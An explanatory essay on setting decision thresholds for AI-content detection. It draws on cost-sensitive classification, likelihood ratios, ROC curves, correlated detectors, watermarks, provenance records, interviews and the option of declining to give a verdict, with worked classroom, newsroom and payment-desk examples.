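Let *A* be the cost of a false accusation, meaning how much worse it is to accuse an honest writer than to clear them. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to let an AI-generated item through than to catch it. Suppose an essay has a probability *p* of being AI-generated. Calling it AI-generated is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*. Calling it authentic is wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The accusation has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *M*, which rearranges to:

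p > A / (A + M)

If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. An instructor whose flags lead to penalties might choose a threshold near this. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A payment desk that can check a suspicious video call by phoning the supposed caller might reasonably use that threshold, although it would then phone many people whose video calls were genuine.

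In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule for machine learning. Elkan points out that it can be best to act as if the less probable answer were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. The threshold can likewise differ from one photo to the next, and a picture editor may want far stronger evidence before calling a photo of graves fake than before rejecting a celebrity snapshot.

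The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the same rule in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that, under their rule, a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Substituting *M* for B and *A* for H gives *A*/(*A* + *M*) again.

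Doctors have not used the model much. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds have usually seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. They suggest that one reason is double counting, where the same outcome enters both the probability and the costs. An instructor can make a similar mistake by setting *M* high "because everybody is cheating". Widespread cheating already raises *p*, so *M* should reflect only the harm of missing one case of cheating.

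### How strong the evidence has to be

The rule is often easier to use as a test of the evidence. A probability above *A*/(*A* + *M*) is the same as odds above *A*/*M*, and the odds after a check are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Calling an item AI-generated is therefore justified only if:

likelihood ratio > [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × (A / M)

This form comes from signal detection theory, where David Green and John Swets's 1966 textbook made it standard. The table gives the threshold that the likelihood ratio must exceed.

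| Relative costs | 1% prevalence | 5% prevalence | 20% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation 10 times as bad | 990 | 190 | 40 | 10 |
| Both equally bad | 99 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Miss 50 times as bad | 2 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

A detector with a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% has a likelihood ratio of 194. At 5% prevalence and a cost ratio of ten to one, an accusation requires a likelihood ratio above 190, which this detector just exceeds. At 1% prevalence the required ratio rises to 990, so the instructor should not accuse anyone on the strength of a flag alone. A tool that wrongly flags only one human essay in 10,000 would still exceed that ratio easily.

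The pass at 5% prevalence is too narrow to rely on. An instructor who estimated the 0.5% false positive rate from five false flags in 1,000 old essays can't rule out a true rate of 1.2%, which would cut the likelihood ratio to about 80.

A bar below 1 means the item should count as suspect until evidence points the other way. If 5% of the calls that reach a payment desk are fake and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 0.38. A clean result from the detector with 97% sensitivity has a likelihood ratio of 0.03, which is low enough to let the payment go ahead. A clean result from a tool that catches only a fifth of fakes has a ratio of 0.8, still above the bar, even if the tool never flags a genuine call. The desk gains nothing by running that tool, because the clerk would have to phone back whatever the result.

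### Moving along the ROC curve

So far we have treated the detector's error rates as fixed, but a user who can see its scores can choose among many pairs of rates by moving the threshold. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with a radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. The radiologist might then catch 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those figures to 95% and 50%, catching 15 more of every 100 cancers but alarming 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

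Plotting such pairs for every possible threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, gives the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the tool flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. If the tool is no better than chance, its curve follows the diagonal between those corners. A better tool's curve bows towards the top left. Changing the threshold moves the user along the curve, which trades one type of error for the other. To reach a higher curve, the user needs a better tool or more evidence.

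The slope of the curve is how many percentage points of sensitivity the user gains for each extra point of false positives. Loosening the threshold is worthwhile as long as the slope exceeds the bar in the previous table. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* works through a disease for which a miss shortens life by half a year and a false alarm shortens it by a twentieth of a year. At 10% prevalence, the best point on its example curve has a slope of 0.9, with 80% sensitivity and a 17% false-positive rate. At 1% prevalence, the best point has a slope of 9.9, with 42% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate.

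Jabarian and Imas published enough results to trace part of the curve for one text detector, Originality.ai, on passages by Claude Opus 4. The table below applies the published error rates to 10,000 essays, of which 500 are AI-generated, and adds up the cost of the mistakes, counting each error of the less serious kind as 1.

| False-positive rate | AI texts caught | False flags | AI texts missed | Cost if a false accusation is 10 times as bad | Cost if both are equally bad | Cost if a miss is 50 times as bad |
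|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 25,000 |
| 0.05% | 49% | 5 | 256 | **304** | 261 | 12,827 |
| 0.55% | 77% | 52 | 115 | 638 | **167** | 5,812 |
| 1.04% | 86% | 99 | 68 | 1,056 | **167** | 3,519 |
| 4.76% | 99% | 452 | 4 | 4,526 | 456 | **645** |
| 8.76% | 100% | 832 | 0 | 8,322 | 832 | 832 |

The passages were reviews, news and novels, so the totals only illustrate the classroom case. But they show how much the best setting depends on how bad each kind of error is. For an instructor who considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a miss, the least harmful setting lets half of the AI essays through. Even at the setting with a false-positive rate of only 0.55%, using the detector does more harm than having no detector.

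The 0.05% rate comes from one false flag among 1,992 human passages, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.28%. At that rate, even the strictest setting would be slightly worse than using no detector.

The average strength of a setting's flags is not enough to judge it by, because strong flags can raise the average above the bar even when the flags added by loosening the threshold fall below it. If the bar is a likelihood ratio of 50, flags at the 1.04% setting clear it with an overall ratio of 83, but the flags gained by loosening the threshold from 0.55% to 1.04% have a ratio of only 19.

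### The error no threshold can remove

How high the curve can go depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. Schnell's limit is half the overlap when the two are equally common. It is easiest to see in an invented example where people and AI write only three kinds of essay.

| | Plain | Mixed | Quirky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human essays | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of AI essays | 70% | 30% | 0% |

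When human and AI essays are equally common, an ideal detector based on these shares labels a plain essay AI and a quirky one human. A mixed essay is equally likely to come from either source. If the detector labels mixed essays AI, it flags 40% of human essays and misses no AI ones. If it labels them human, it flags 10% of human essays and misses 30% of AI ones. Either way, it is wrong 20% of the time.

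The overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each column, 10% + 30% + 0%, or 40%, and half of that is the same 20%. Statisticians call one minus the overlap the *total variation distance*, or TV, which gives Schnell's formula:

lowest average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 when people and AI write the same mix of texts, in which case no detector can beat a coin toss. It is 1 only when no text could come from both. When prevalence and costs are unequal, the ideal detector weights each source's probability of producing the text by that source's prevalence and the cost of misclassifying it, which gives the likelihood-ratio rule.

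Detection can still be accurate under this bound. TV is also the largest possible gap between any detector's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. If a detector's true rates on some collection are 97% and 0.5%, TV there is at least 0.965, so the unavoidable error is at most 1.75%. The overlap may be much larger for other texts because, as Schnell stresses, there is no single distribution of human writing or of AI writing. Paraphrasing can bring the human and AI distributions closer together. A longer extract will often improve the ideal detector and can't make it worse.

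### Costs that nobody chose

Many published thresholds come from formulas that leave out the costs of errors. A popular method picks the threshold that maximises *Youden's index* (J), the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Jabarian and Imas used this method to choose the thresholds for their headline error rates. W. J. Youden, who proposed the index in 1950, wrote that it treated false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable.

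Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that maximizing J treats a miss and a false accusation as equally bad only when prevalence is 50%. J is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, because before that each extra percentage point of false positives adds more than one percentage point of sensitivity. That threshold is the best choice only if (1 − prevalence)/prevalence × *A*/*M* = 1, where *A* is the harm of a false accusation and *M* the harm of a miss. Choosing it therefore treats a miss as (1 − prevalence)/prevalence times as bad as a false accusation, which is 19 times at 5% prevalence and 99 times at 1%.

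An instructor who receives few AI essays and adopts the threshold with the highest J is acting as if missing an AI essay were far worse than accusing an honest student, though most instructors believe the opposite. Among the settings in the Originality.ai table, J is highest at the 4.76% false-positive rate. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, that setting does about nine times as much harm as using no detector.

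Smits still sees a use for J when a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, because a test should then catch nearly every case, and J favours such tests. J might also suit an instructor who rereads an essay after it is flagged, but not one who reports it to the integrity office.

Maximising accuracy also implies a cost ratio of 1 to 1, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. That puts the threshold at a probability of 50%, and Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms use this threshold implicitly. With this threshold, the instructor would accuse a student whenever AI authorship was more likely than not.

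Any threshold a person picks will be the best one for some cost ratio, even if they doubt they can name a ratio and so prefer a formula that doesn't require one. Smits adds that an exact figure is unnecessary, since even a rough judgement of which error matters more is a better guide than using J by default.

### Capping false accusations

Jabarian and Imas propose a different method, the *policy cap*. The institution first decides the highest false-positive rate it will accept. It then runs the detector on texts it knows humans wrote, finds the threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within the cap, and checks how much AI text the detector misses at that threshold. The institution can instead cap the miss rate, which would suit a payment desk.

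Capping the false-positive rate makes detectors comparable even though a score of 0.9 means something different on each of them. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of the passages by any of the four AI models, and Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed every passage because its scores were so coarse that its false-positive rate jumped from zero to 0.71%, so it could stay under the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed less than 3%. A buyer comparing the detectors at their default settings would not have learned this.

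Some caps on the false positive rate are too strict to test. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, but a single false flag among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, and Pangram and Originality.ai each had one false flag.

The cap's main weakness is that it doesn't depend on prevalence. If only one essay in a thousand is AI-generated, a department that caps its false positive rate at 0.5% and buys a detector that catches 97% of AI essays can keep to its policy while five in six of the students it accuses are innocent.

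Like J, a cap on the false-positive rate implies a ratio between the harm of a false accusation and the harm of a miss, and that ratio changes with prevalence. Among the settings in the Originality.ai table, the one with a false-positive rate of about 0.55% does the least expected harm at 5% prevalence only if a false accusation is between one and three times as bad as a miss. At 50% prevalence, a false accusation would have to be between 19 and 57 times as bad.

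There is still a good case for capping the false positive rate. A university committee may well agree that a detector should flag no more than one in a thousand honest essays, even if its members never agree on how many undetected AI-written essays are as bad as one false accusation, a question some will find offensive.

The stronger argument is about fairness to each student. An instructor who minimises total cost will flag essays more readily as cheating spreads. With Originality.ai's rates and a cost ratio of ten to one, the best of the listed settings has a false-positive rate of 0.05% when 5% of essays are AI-generated, but 1.04% when half are. An honest student would be about 20 times as likely to be falsely accused in the second case, only because more classmates cheated. Anyone who thinks students have a right not to be wrongly accused will find that hard to justify. Under a cap on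 the false-positive rate, an honest student's risk stays the same however many classmates cheat.

But that right also matters after the flag, and a panel that treats flags as proof when most of them are wrong doesn't protect a student well. An institution can both cap the false-positive rate and refuse to accuse anyone unless the probability that the accusation is correct, given the local prevalence, is above *A*/(*A* + *M*).

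### Net benefit when people disagree

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, made costs easier to discuss by working back to them from the probability at which a person would act. In an example from *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), a doctor is willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An instructor can likewise say how sure they would need to be before reporting a student. An answer of 91% implies that a false accusation is about ten times as bad as a miss, and 98% implies about 49 times.

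The *net benefit* of a tool is the share of items that it correctly flags, minus a penalty for those that it wrongly flags:

net benefit = prevalence × sensitivity − (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × (A / M)

Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, so a detector with a negative net benefit is worse than no detector. For the detector that catches 97% of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones, the net benefit at 5% prevalence and a cost ratio of ten to one is 0.0485 − 0.0475 = 0.001. Checking 10,000 essays is then worth as much as catching ten AI essays with no false accusations, which may not justify the effort of running the detector. At 1% prevalence, the net benefit falls to about −0.04.

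For any single cost ratio, net benefit ranks the settings as expected cost does. It becomes more useful when people disagree, because they can plot it over every cost ratio that anyone in the group finds reasonable. Suppose some members of a department think a false accusation is four times as bad as a miss, and others think it is 40 times as bad. With Originality.ai's rates at 5% prevalence, the strictest setting in the table has the highest net benefit for every ratio from about 3 to about 51, so both groups can choose it without resolving their disagreement. A colleague who thought both errors equally bad would want a looser setting, and the department would then have to settle the dispute or agree on a cap.

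Net benefit also reveals poorly calibrated probabilities, which the ROC curve doesn't. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten. The ranking of patients and the ROC curve stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk now sees 4% and turns down a biopsy he needs. If a detector's scores are inflated, an instructor could make the opposite error by acting on a "95%" that exceeds a carefully chosen threshold of 91% but isn't a reliable probability.

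Vickers and colleagues argue that people should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if its lead is not statistically significant, much as a commuter takes the bus that has been faster on average. This makes sense for someone who has to decide today, but the department can wait. Its preferred setting depends on one false flag in 1,992 passages, so it would do better to test a few thousand more old essays first.

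Waiting can also be the right response to a single doubtful item. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer replaced their single threshold with two. A doctor withholds treatment when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without further tests when it is above the upper one, and orders a test when it is in between.

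## Getting more evidence before answering

In Pauker and Kassirer's model, a doctor orders a test only when its result could change the treatment. Before running another check on a flagged essay, an instructor can likewise ask whether any result would change what happens to the student.

At 1% prevalence, a flag from the tool with 97% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate makes it about 66% likely that AI wrote the essay, which is below the 91% an instructor needs if a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss. If a second check has a likelihood ratio of 3, a positive result raises the probability only to about 85%, and a negative one lowers it. The instructor would not accuse the student in either case, so the check is pointless unless another can follow it. Positive results from two such checks would raise the probability to about 95%, if the checks err independently.

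A check that could change the decision still has to be worth the burden it imposes. Suppose a missed AI essay counts as 1 unit of harm and a false accusation as 10. If the probability that the essay is AI-written is 66%, doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.66. If a second tool is as accurate as the first and errs independently, the instructor can accuse only when both tools flag the essay, which lowers the expected harm to 0.34 × 0.005 × 10 + 0.66 × 0.03, or about 0.04. The second check therefore reduces expected harm by about 0.6 of a missed essay. Pasting the text into another detector is a far smaller burden than that. An interview is a larger one, and an honest student bears part of it.

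### Detectors that make the same mistakes

When two tools err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Their errors are independent if one tool being wrong about an essay doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong about it, both among human essays and among AI essays.

Suppose each of two tools catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If their errors are independent, both flag a given human essay only 0.01% of the time. If the second tool repeats 30% of the first one's false flags, that rises to 0.3%. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.30, or 3, instead of 90. If AI wrote 1% of all the essays, one flagged by both tools is 99% likely to be AI-written when the errors are independent, but only 73% likely when they overlap this much.

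Real detectors can make many of the same errors. Schnell notes that in the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays by non-native speakers, and at least one flagged 89. If their errors had been independent, with the same average false-positive rate of 61.3%, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most. Several early detectors relied on *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and the 18 essays had unusually low perplexity. A single change in wording also made most of the detectors miss at once. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average flag rate fell to 11.6%.

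An instructor can measure the overlap by running both tools on old essays and checking how many of the first tool's false flags the second repeats. But 1,000 essays at a 1% false-positive rate yield only about ten false flags. If the second tool repeats three of them, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Software can also combine detectors automatically. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built from three open image detectors. One detector came in three versions, so there were five scores in total, which a further model combined into a single probability. They tested the system on 1,000 photographs of real faces and 1,000 faces generated by StyleGAN, an image generator from 2019.

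| | AI faces caught | Real faces flagged | Flags right at 50% prevalence | Flags right at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 90% | 0.7% | 99% | 57% |
| Combined system | 96% | 6.6% | 94% | 13% |
| Combined system, refitted on these faces | 98% | 2.0% | 98% | 33% |

The single detector and the original system both classified 94.7% of the faces correctly, so a buyer comparing accuracy would have seen no difference. The system caught a few more fakes but wrongly flagged more than nine times as many real faces. Part of the gap comes from using a threshold of 0.5 for both. A stricter threshold would have made the system's flags more reliable, but the system was also slightly worse at ranking fakes above real faces.

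Refitting the combining model on faces of the same kind made the system more accurate than the single detector, even after the researchers calibrated that detector on the same faces. Combining can therefore help, but it requires labelled examples similar to the items people will check, and few instructors or picture editors have such examples.

The worst rule that Singh and colleagues tried was to flag a face whenever any detector's score was high enough. Accuracy fell to 72%, because one detector wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces. Someone who tries one tool after another until one flags the photo is applying this rule by hand. Using several versions of one tool doesn't help much. Two versions of the same detector disagreed on 14% of the faces, the lowest figure for any pair, while the average was 34%.

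The system also mishandled missing scores. When the researchers gave it a one-pixel image, four scores were missing and the fifth strongly indicated "real", but the system reported a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. They suggest giving no verdict unless at least two different kinds of detector have returned a score.

The exact percentages won't apply to current fakes. The generator is old, and the real and AI faces had different JPEG settings, so software could tell them apart from those settings alone. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, neither the system nor any of its detectors was measurably better than guessing.

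### Forty essays from one student

Even with a single detector, a student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay checked. If a student submits 40 honest essays during a degree and the false-positive rate is 0.5%, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%, assuming independent errors. An instructor who checks one honest essay from each of 40 students has the same chance of seeing at least one false flag.

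The result is very different if the errors cluster on certain writers. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of the essays by the one student in twenty whose style resembles AI writing, and none of the essays by other students. The average false-positive rate is still 0.5%.

| Honest students who receive, over 40 essays | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| at least one false flag | 18% | 4.9% |
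| at least two | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| at least three | 0.1% | 3.9% |

Clustering leaves most students unaffected, but the others receive an average of four false flags each. A university that waited for three flags as a precaution would still accuse about 39 in 1,000 honest students, compared with about one in 1,000 if the errors were independent. The records of those 39 students would also look especially damning.

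The instructor can check whether false flags cluster on this student by running the detector on work the student wrote under supervision. If the detector flags that work too, its other flags on this student are weak evidence. A clean result is less informative, because a detector that flags 10% of a student's honest essays would still flag none of five 59% of the time.

### Watermarks and signed records

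A watermark check looks for a pattern that the maker of an AI tool has hidden in its output. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, changes the pixels of images and video and the frequencies of audio in ways that people can't perceive. Provenance records are signed files that are attached to a photo or video and describe its origin, its edits and any use of AI. The main standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

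In both tests, one result is much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose that 30% of the fakes an editor receives carry a readable mark, and that the checker wrongly reports a mark in 0.1% of real photos. Finding a mark then has a likelihood ratio of 300, which raises a 50% probability that a photo is fake to 99.7%. Finding no mark has a ratio of about 0.7, since 70% of fakes and nearly all real photos lack one, and lowers the probability only from 50% to 41%.

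Nobody knows what share of fakes carry a mark. In October 2026 Google opened a public portal that reads SynthID marks from four companies, with a warning that it "is not a general AI detector". *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May. But that count includes every harmless picture people have made with its tools, and someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark.

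Each checker covers different companies, as a guide by the European Broadcasting Union, EBU (2026), explains.

| Checker | What it looks for | Media |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID portal | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video, audio |
| Gemini, Google's assistant | SynthID marks and C2PA records | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's checker | SynthID marks and C2PA records from OpenAI's own tools | Images, audio |
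| Meta's checker | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Images, video, audio |
| TikTok's checker | C2PA records and invisible marks from ByteDance's tools | Images, video |
| Anthropic's detection service, with restricted access | Marks in text from Claude | Text |

Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Apple support is coming to Google's portal. A reader who asks Gemini about a photo should ask specifically whether it found a mark, because a verdict based on how the photo looks is as error-prone as any other assistant's guess.

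SynthID seems to survive ordinary handling well. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) tested a version for partner companies on 10,000 images, using 30 kinds of alteration such as compression, cropping and added noise. With the false-positive rate set at 0.1%, the detector found the watermark in 99.98% of altered images, and in 99.72% when every alteration was at its most severe. Google was testing its own product, and the test covered everyday changes rather than deliberate removal. The EBU found that SynthID missed a Google AI image when somebody photographed it on a screen, and in a Reuters test in July, Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after cropping.

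Other watermarks are more fragile. Jia and colleagues report that VINE-R, among the most durable they compare, survived regeneration by an AI model 99.8% of the time, but only 36.3% of the time when a model turned the marked image into a video. They also describe an audit in which a single marked image was enough to remove or imitate the watermarks of one family of generators. Somebody could forge a mark to make a real photo look AI-generated, so even a detected watermark isn't absolute proof that AI made the image.

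### When a watermark in text is a false alarm

A watermark hit can be much weaker evidence when the content is text. A text watermark usually nudges a model's choice of words according to a secret key, and the detector measures how closely a text follows the resulting pattern. Human writing can match that pattern by chance. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors keep to an advertised 1% false-positive rate.

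Researchers set the threshold of the SynthID text detector separately for 1,000 different keys, using ordinary web pages. On other pages from the same source, the false positive rate stayed close to 1% for almost every key. On unwatermarked Python code, the average key flagged more than a third of the samples, so a hit had a likelihood ratio of less than 3 instead of about 100. Across all the text collections, the false positive rate stayed close to 1% on roughly half and exceeded 1% with practically every key on the others.

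The false-positive rate of OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, stayed near 1% when Dao and colleagues averaged over keys, but some keys flagged more than twice as much human text as advertised. A company uses one key for everything, so its users get that key's error rate, not the average. For textGrain and most of the other watermarks in the study, a far stricter threshold solved the problem and missed little of the AI text in long passages. The SynthID text detector has no theoretical error rate to adjust, so this solution doesn't apply to it.

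Google uses SynthID for text in Gemini, and Anthropic has adapted it for Claude. Neither has published its exact detector, so Dao and colleagues tested the published version they think Google most likely uses. They also had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report. The deployed tools may do better than the versions they tested. Still, an instructor should ask for the false-positive rate on student essays before treating a text watermark as proof.

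The instructor should also ask what a correct watermark detection would show. Anthropic marks text from Claude models launched in the EU since August 2, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that the mark can appear even if Claude only proofread or translated something a person wrote. In a course that permits proofreading with AI, a correct detection would not show whether the student cheated.

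A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text, even when the AI tool adds watermarks. *Watermarking* (2026) simulates a test whose provider tuned it to miss about 10% of watermarked texts in clean AI output. On watermarked text of the kind people might encounter in practice, the test missed between 80% and 99.8%. If it missed 90%, a student's essay in which it found no watermark would be almost as suspicious after the check as before.

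### When a missing record counts

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as evidence "when present and silent when absent". Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record, so a picture that has circulated on social media has usually lost any it had. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI adds both C2PA records and SynthID watermarks because a record gives more detail, while a watermark more often survives a screenshot.

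Checking for both marks makes a hit more likely. But if most unmarked fakes come from programs that add neither, finding neither is hardly more reassuring than finding no watermark. The editor would learn more by using a different portal to check for a second company's marks.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing provenance record can count against an item only where authentic items normally have one. Suppose a news agency's cameras sign every photo, 95% of the records survive delivery, and fakes never have one. If a picture that supposedly comes straight from the agency has no record, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.05, or 20, in favour of a fake. A missing record is almost no evidence against a photo from a stranger's phone, though this could change as more cameras sign their pictures. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone to do so in its camera app, according to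 Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*.

### Evidence from outside the item

Drafts, original files and other people's photographs can add more evidence than a second detector, because they seldom mislead for the same reasons as the first detector.

A reverse image search is also more informative when it finds a match than when it doesn't. If it finds a copy of the picture from before image generators existed, AI didn't make the picture, although the caption may still be false. If it finds nothing, the editor has learned little, because a new photograph has no older copies either. GPT-5's answer about the Reuters picture from Gaza didn't take this into account.

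An editor who can reach the photographer can ask for the original file and the frames from just before and after, because someone faking the picture would have to fake a consistent series. The original also lets the editor rerun the detector without the compression that social networks add, which may have caused the flag. With an anonymous war photo, neither step is possible, so the editor has to compare it with satellite images, other footage or accounts from people who were there.

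For an essay, the equivalent evidence is its editing history. Suppose that 80% of honest students can produce a detailed history, and that 10% of students who submit AI essays can too, perhaps because they typed the text out gradually. For the essay at 66%, a detailed history lowers the probability to about 20%. The lack of one raises it to about 90%, still just short of the instructor's 91% threshold.

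That increase depends on honest students keeping good records. If only half of them can produce a history, a missing history raises the probability to just 78%. If an instructor tells students at the start of the course to keep their drafts, both the presence and the absence of a history become stronger evidence.

### Asking the author

Schnell argues that questioning a student is a different experiment from inspecting an essay, and draws a comparison with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. In that game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with hidden respondents and tries to tell a machine from a person. The interrogator can follow up on a strange answer or return to an earlier point, while a detector gets only the finished text.

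For a finished essay, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing sets the lowest possible error. An interrogator can instead choose the questions that drive the two kinds of respondent furthest apart:

lowest average error with questions = ½ × (1 − largest TV that any questioning strategy can achieve)

Here TV compares the complete exchanges each kind of respondent would produce. A fixed list of questions is one possible strategy, so the freedom to adapt can't make the best achievable result worse and may make it much better. In a classroom, the instructor could ask why the student chose an example, where a quotation came from, or whether the argument still holds under a new assumption. Schnell writes that the remedy for a weak experiment is sometimes to design a better one rather than to use a more confident classifier.

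The instructor can't use the formula to find out how well an actual interview works. Turing's interrogator also had the easier task of telling a human from a machine. The instructor has to tell a student who wrote the essay from one who didn't but may have studied it carefully the night before. The interview is better at showing whether the student understands the argument than whether they wrote the essay. In many courses understanding is what matters, so the instructor could grade the interview and drop the accusation.

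Honest students can also do badly. Schnell mentions time pressure, verbal fluency and unfamiliarity with the format. A student who has just learned they are suspected of misconduct is also unlikely to perform well. Some of these problems may affect the same students detectors wrongly flag. For example, someone working in a second language might write plain, predictable prose and also struggle to defend it aloud.

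Suppose that 70% of students who didn't write their essays fail an interview, compared with 5% of honest students. If the student whose essay is at 66% fails, the probability that they didn't write it rises to about 96%, which is enough for an accusation under the ten-to-one rule. But if 20% of the honest students whom the detector wrongly flags would fail, the probability rises to only 87%, and the instructor should not accuse the student.

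These rates are invented, and an instructor will rarely know the real ones. Asking a random sample of unflagged students the same kinds of questions would give a rough idea of how often honest authors struggle to answer them. In a small class, interviewing everyone would be better still, because no student would be singled out as a suspect.

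## Giving a verdict, a probability or no verdict, with the right warning

An instructor who has run every practical check may still have an essay that is 66% likely to be AI-generated. Pauker and Kassirer's doctor would order another test at such a probability. If there is no other test, or an assistant has to reply straight away, the remaining options are to give a verdict, give the probability, or decline to judge.

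### When to decline

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the option of giving no answer to Chow's 1970 work on how a classifier should trade errors against the cost of declining. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes Chow's cost model, under which a classifier should decline when its best answer has a higher expected cost than declining.

Let *D* be the cost of declining, meaning how much worse it is to give no verdict than to give a correct one. It includes the work of looking for more evidence and any harm from the delay. As before, for an item with a probability *p* of being AI-generated, the verdict "AI" has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A* and the verdict "authentic" one of *p* × *M*. Comparing each with *D* gives two cut-offs:

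say "AI" if p > 1 − D/A

say "authentic" if p < D/M

Declining to give a verdict does the least expected harm when the probability is between the two cut-offs. If the harm is 10 for a false accusation, 1 for a miss and 0.5 for declining, the cut-offs are 50% and 95%, so the instructor should decline to judge the essay at 66%. Chow's own version treated both errors as equally bad, which makes the cut-offs symmetrical, for example 20% and 80%.

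The gap between the cut-offs exists only if D/M is smaller than 1 − D/A, which rearranges to:

D < A × M / (A + M)

The right-hand side is the expected cost of a verdict at the break-even probability, where both verdicts have the same expected cost. At any other probability, one of them has a lower expected cost. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.91. If declining costs that much or more, the instructor should go back to the single threshold of 91%. Declining may be of no use to a payment desk. If "I can't tell" makes the clerk phone the supposed caller, just as "fake" would, declining costs as much as a false alarm and has no advantage over answering "fake".

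*D* also depends on what people do when they get no verdict. If they treat the video as real, *D* is *p* × *M*, the same as if the assistant had called it authentic. An assistant can lower *D* by suggesting a next step that the user can take.

The cut-offs apply to the probability after it has been adjusted for prevalence. The table shows the likelihood ratios that the evidence must reach to meet these cut-offs, using the same three costs.

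| Prevalence | Call it authentic below | Call it AI above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1,881 |
| 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 10% | 9 | 171 |
| 50% | 1 | 19 |

A flag with a likelihood ratio of 194 justifies a verdict of "AI" at 10% prevalence but not at 1% or 5%. If there are only two verdicts to choose from, the same flag also narrowly justifies a verdict of "AI" at 5%.

The instructor doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it is enough to know which side of each cut-off the probability falls on. But a badly wrong probability can put an essay on the wrong side, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. For example, a score of 0.98 calibrated on a balanced collection is above the upper cut-off, but at 1% prevalence it corresponds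 to a probability of 33%, which is below the lower cut-off.

The lower cut-off helps decide whether to act, but it is a poor guide to how a verdict should be worded. An instructor should take no action over an essay that is 45% likely to be AI-generated, but should describe it as having "not enough evidence to act on" rather than as authentic.

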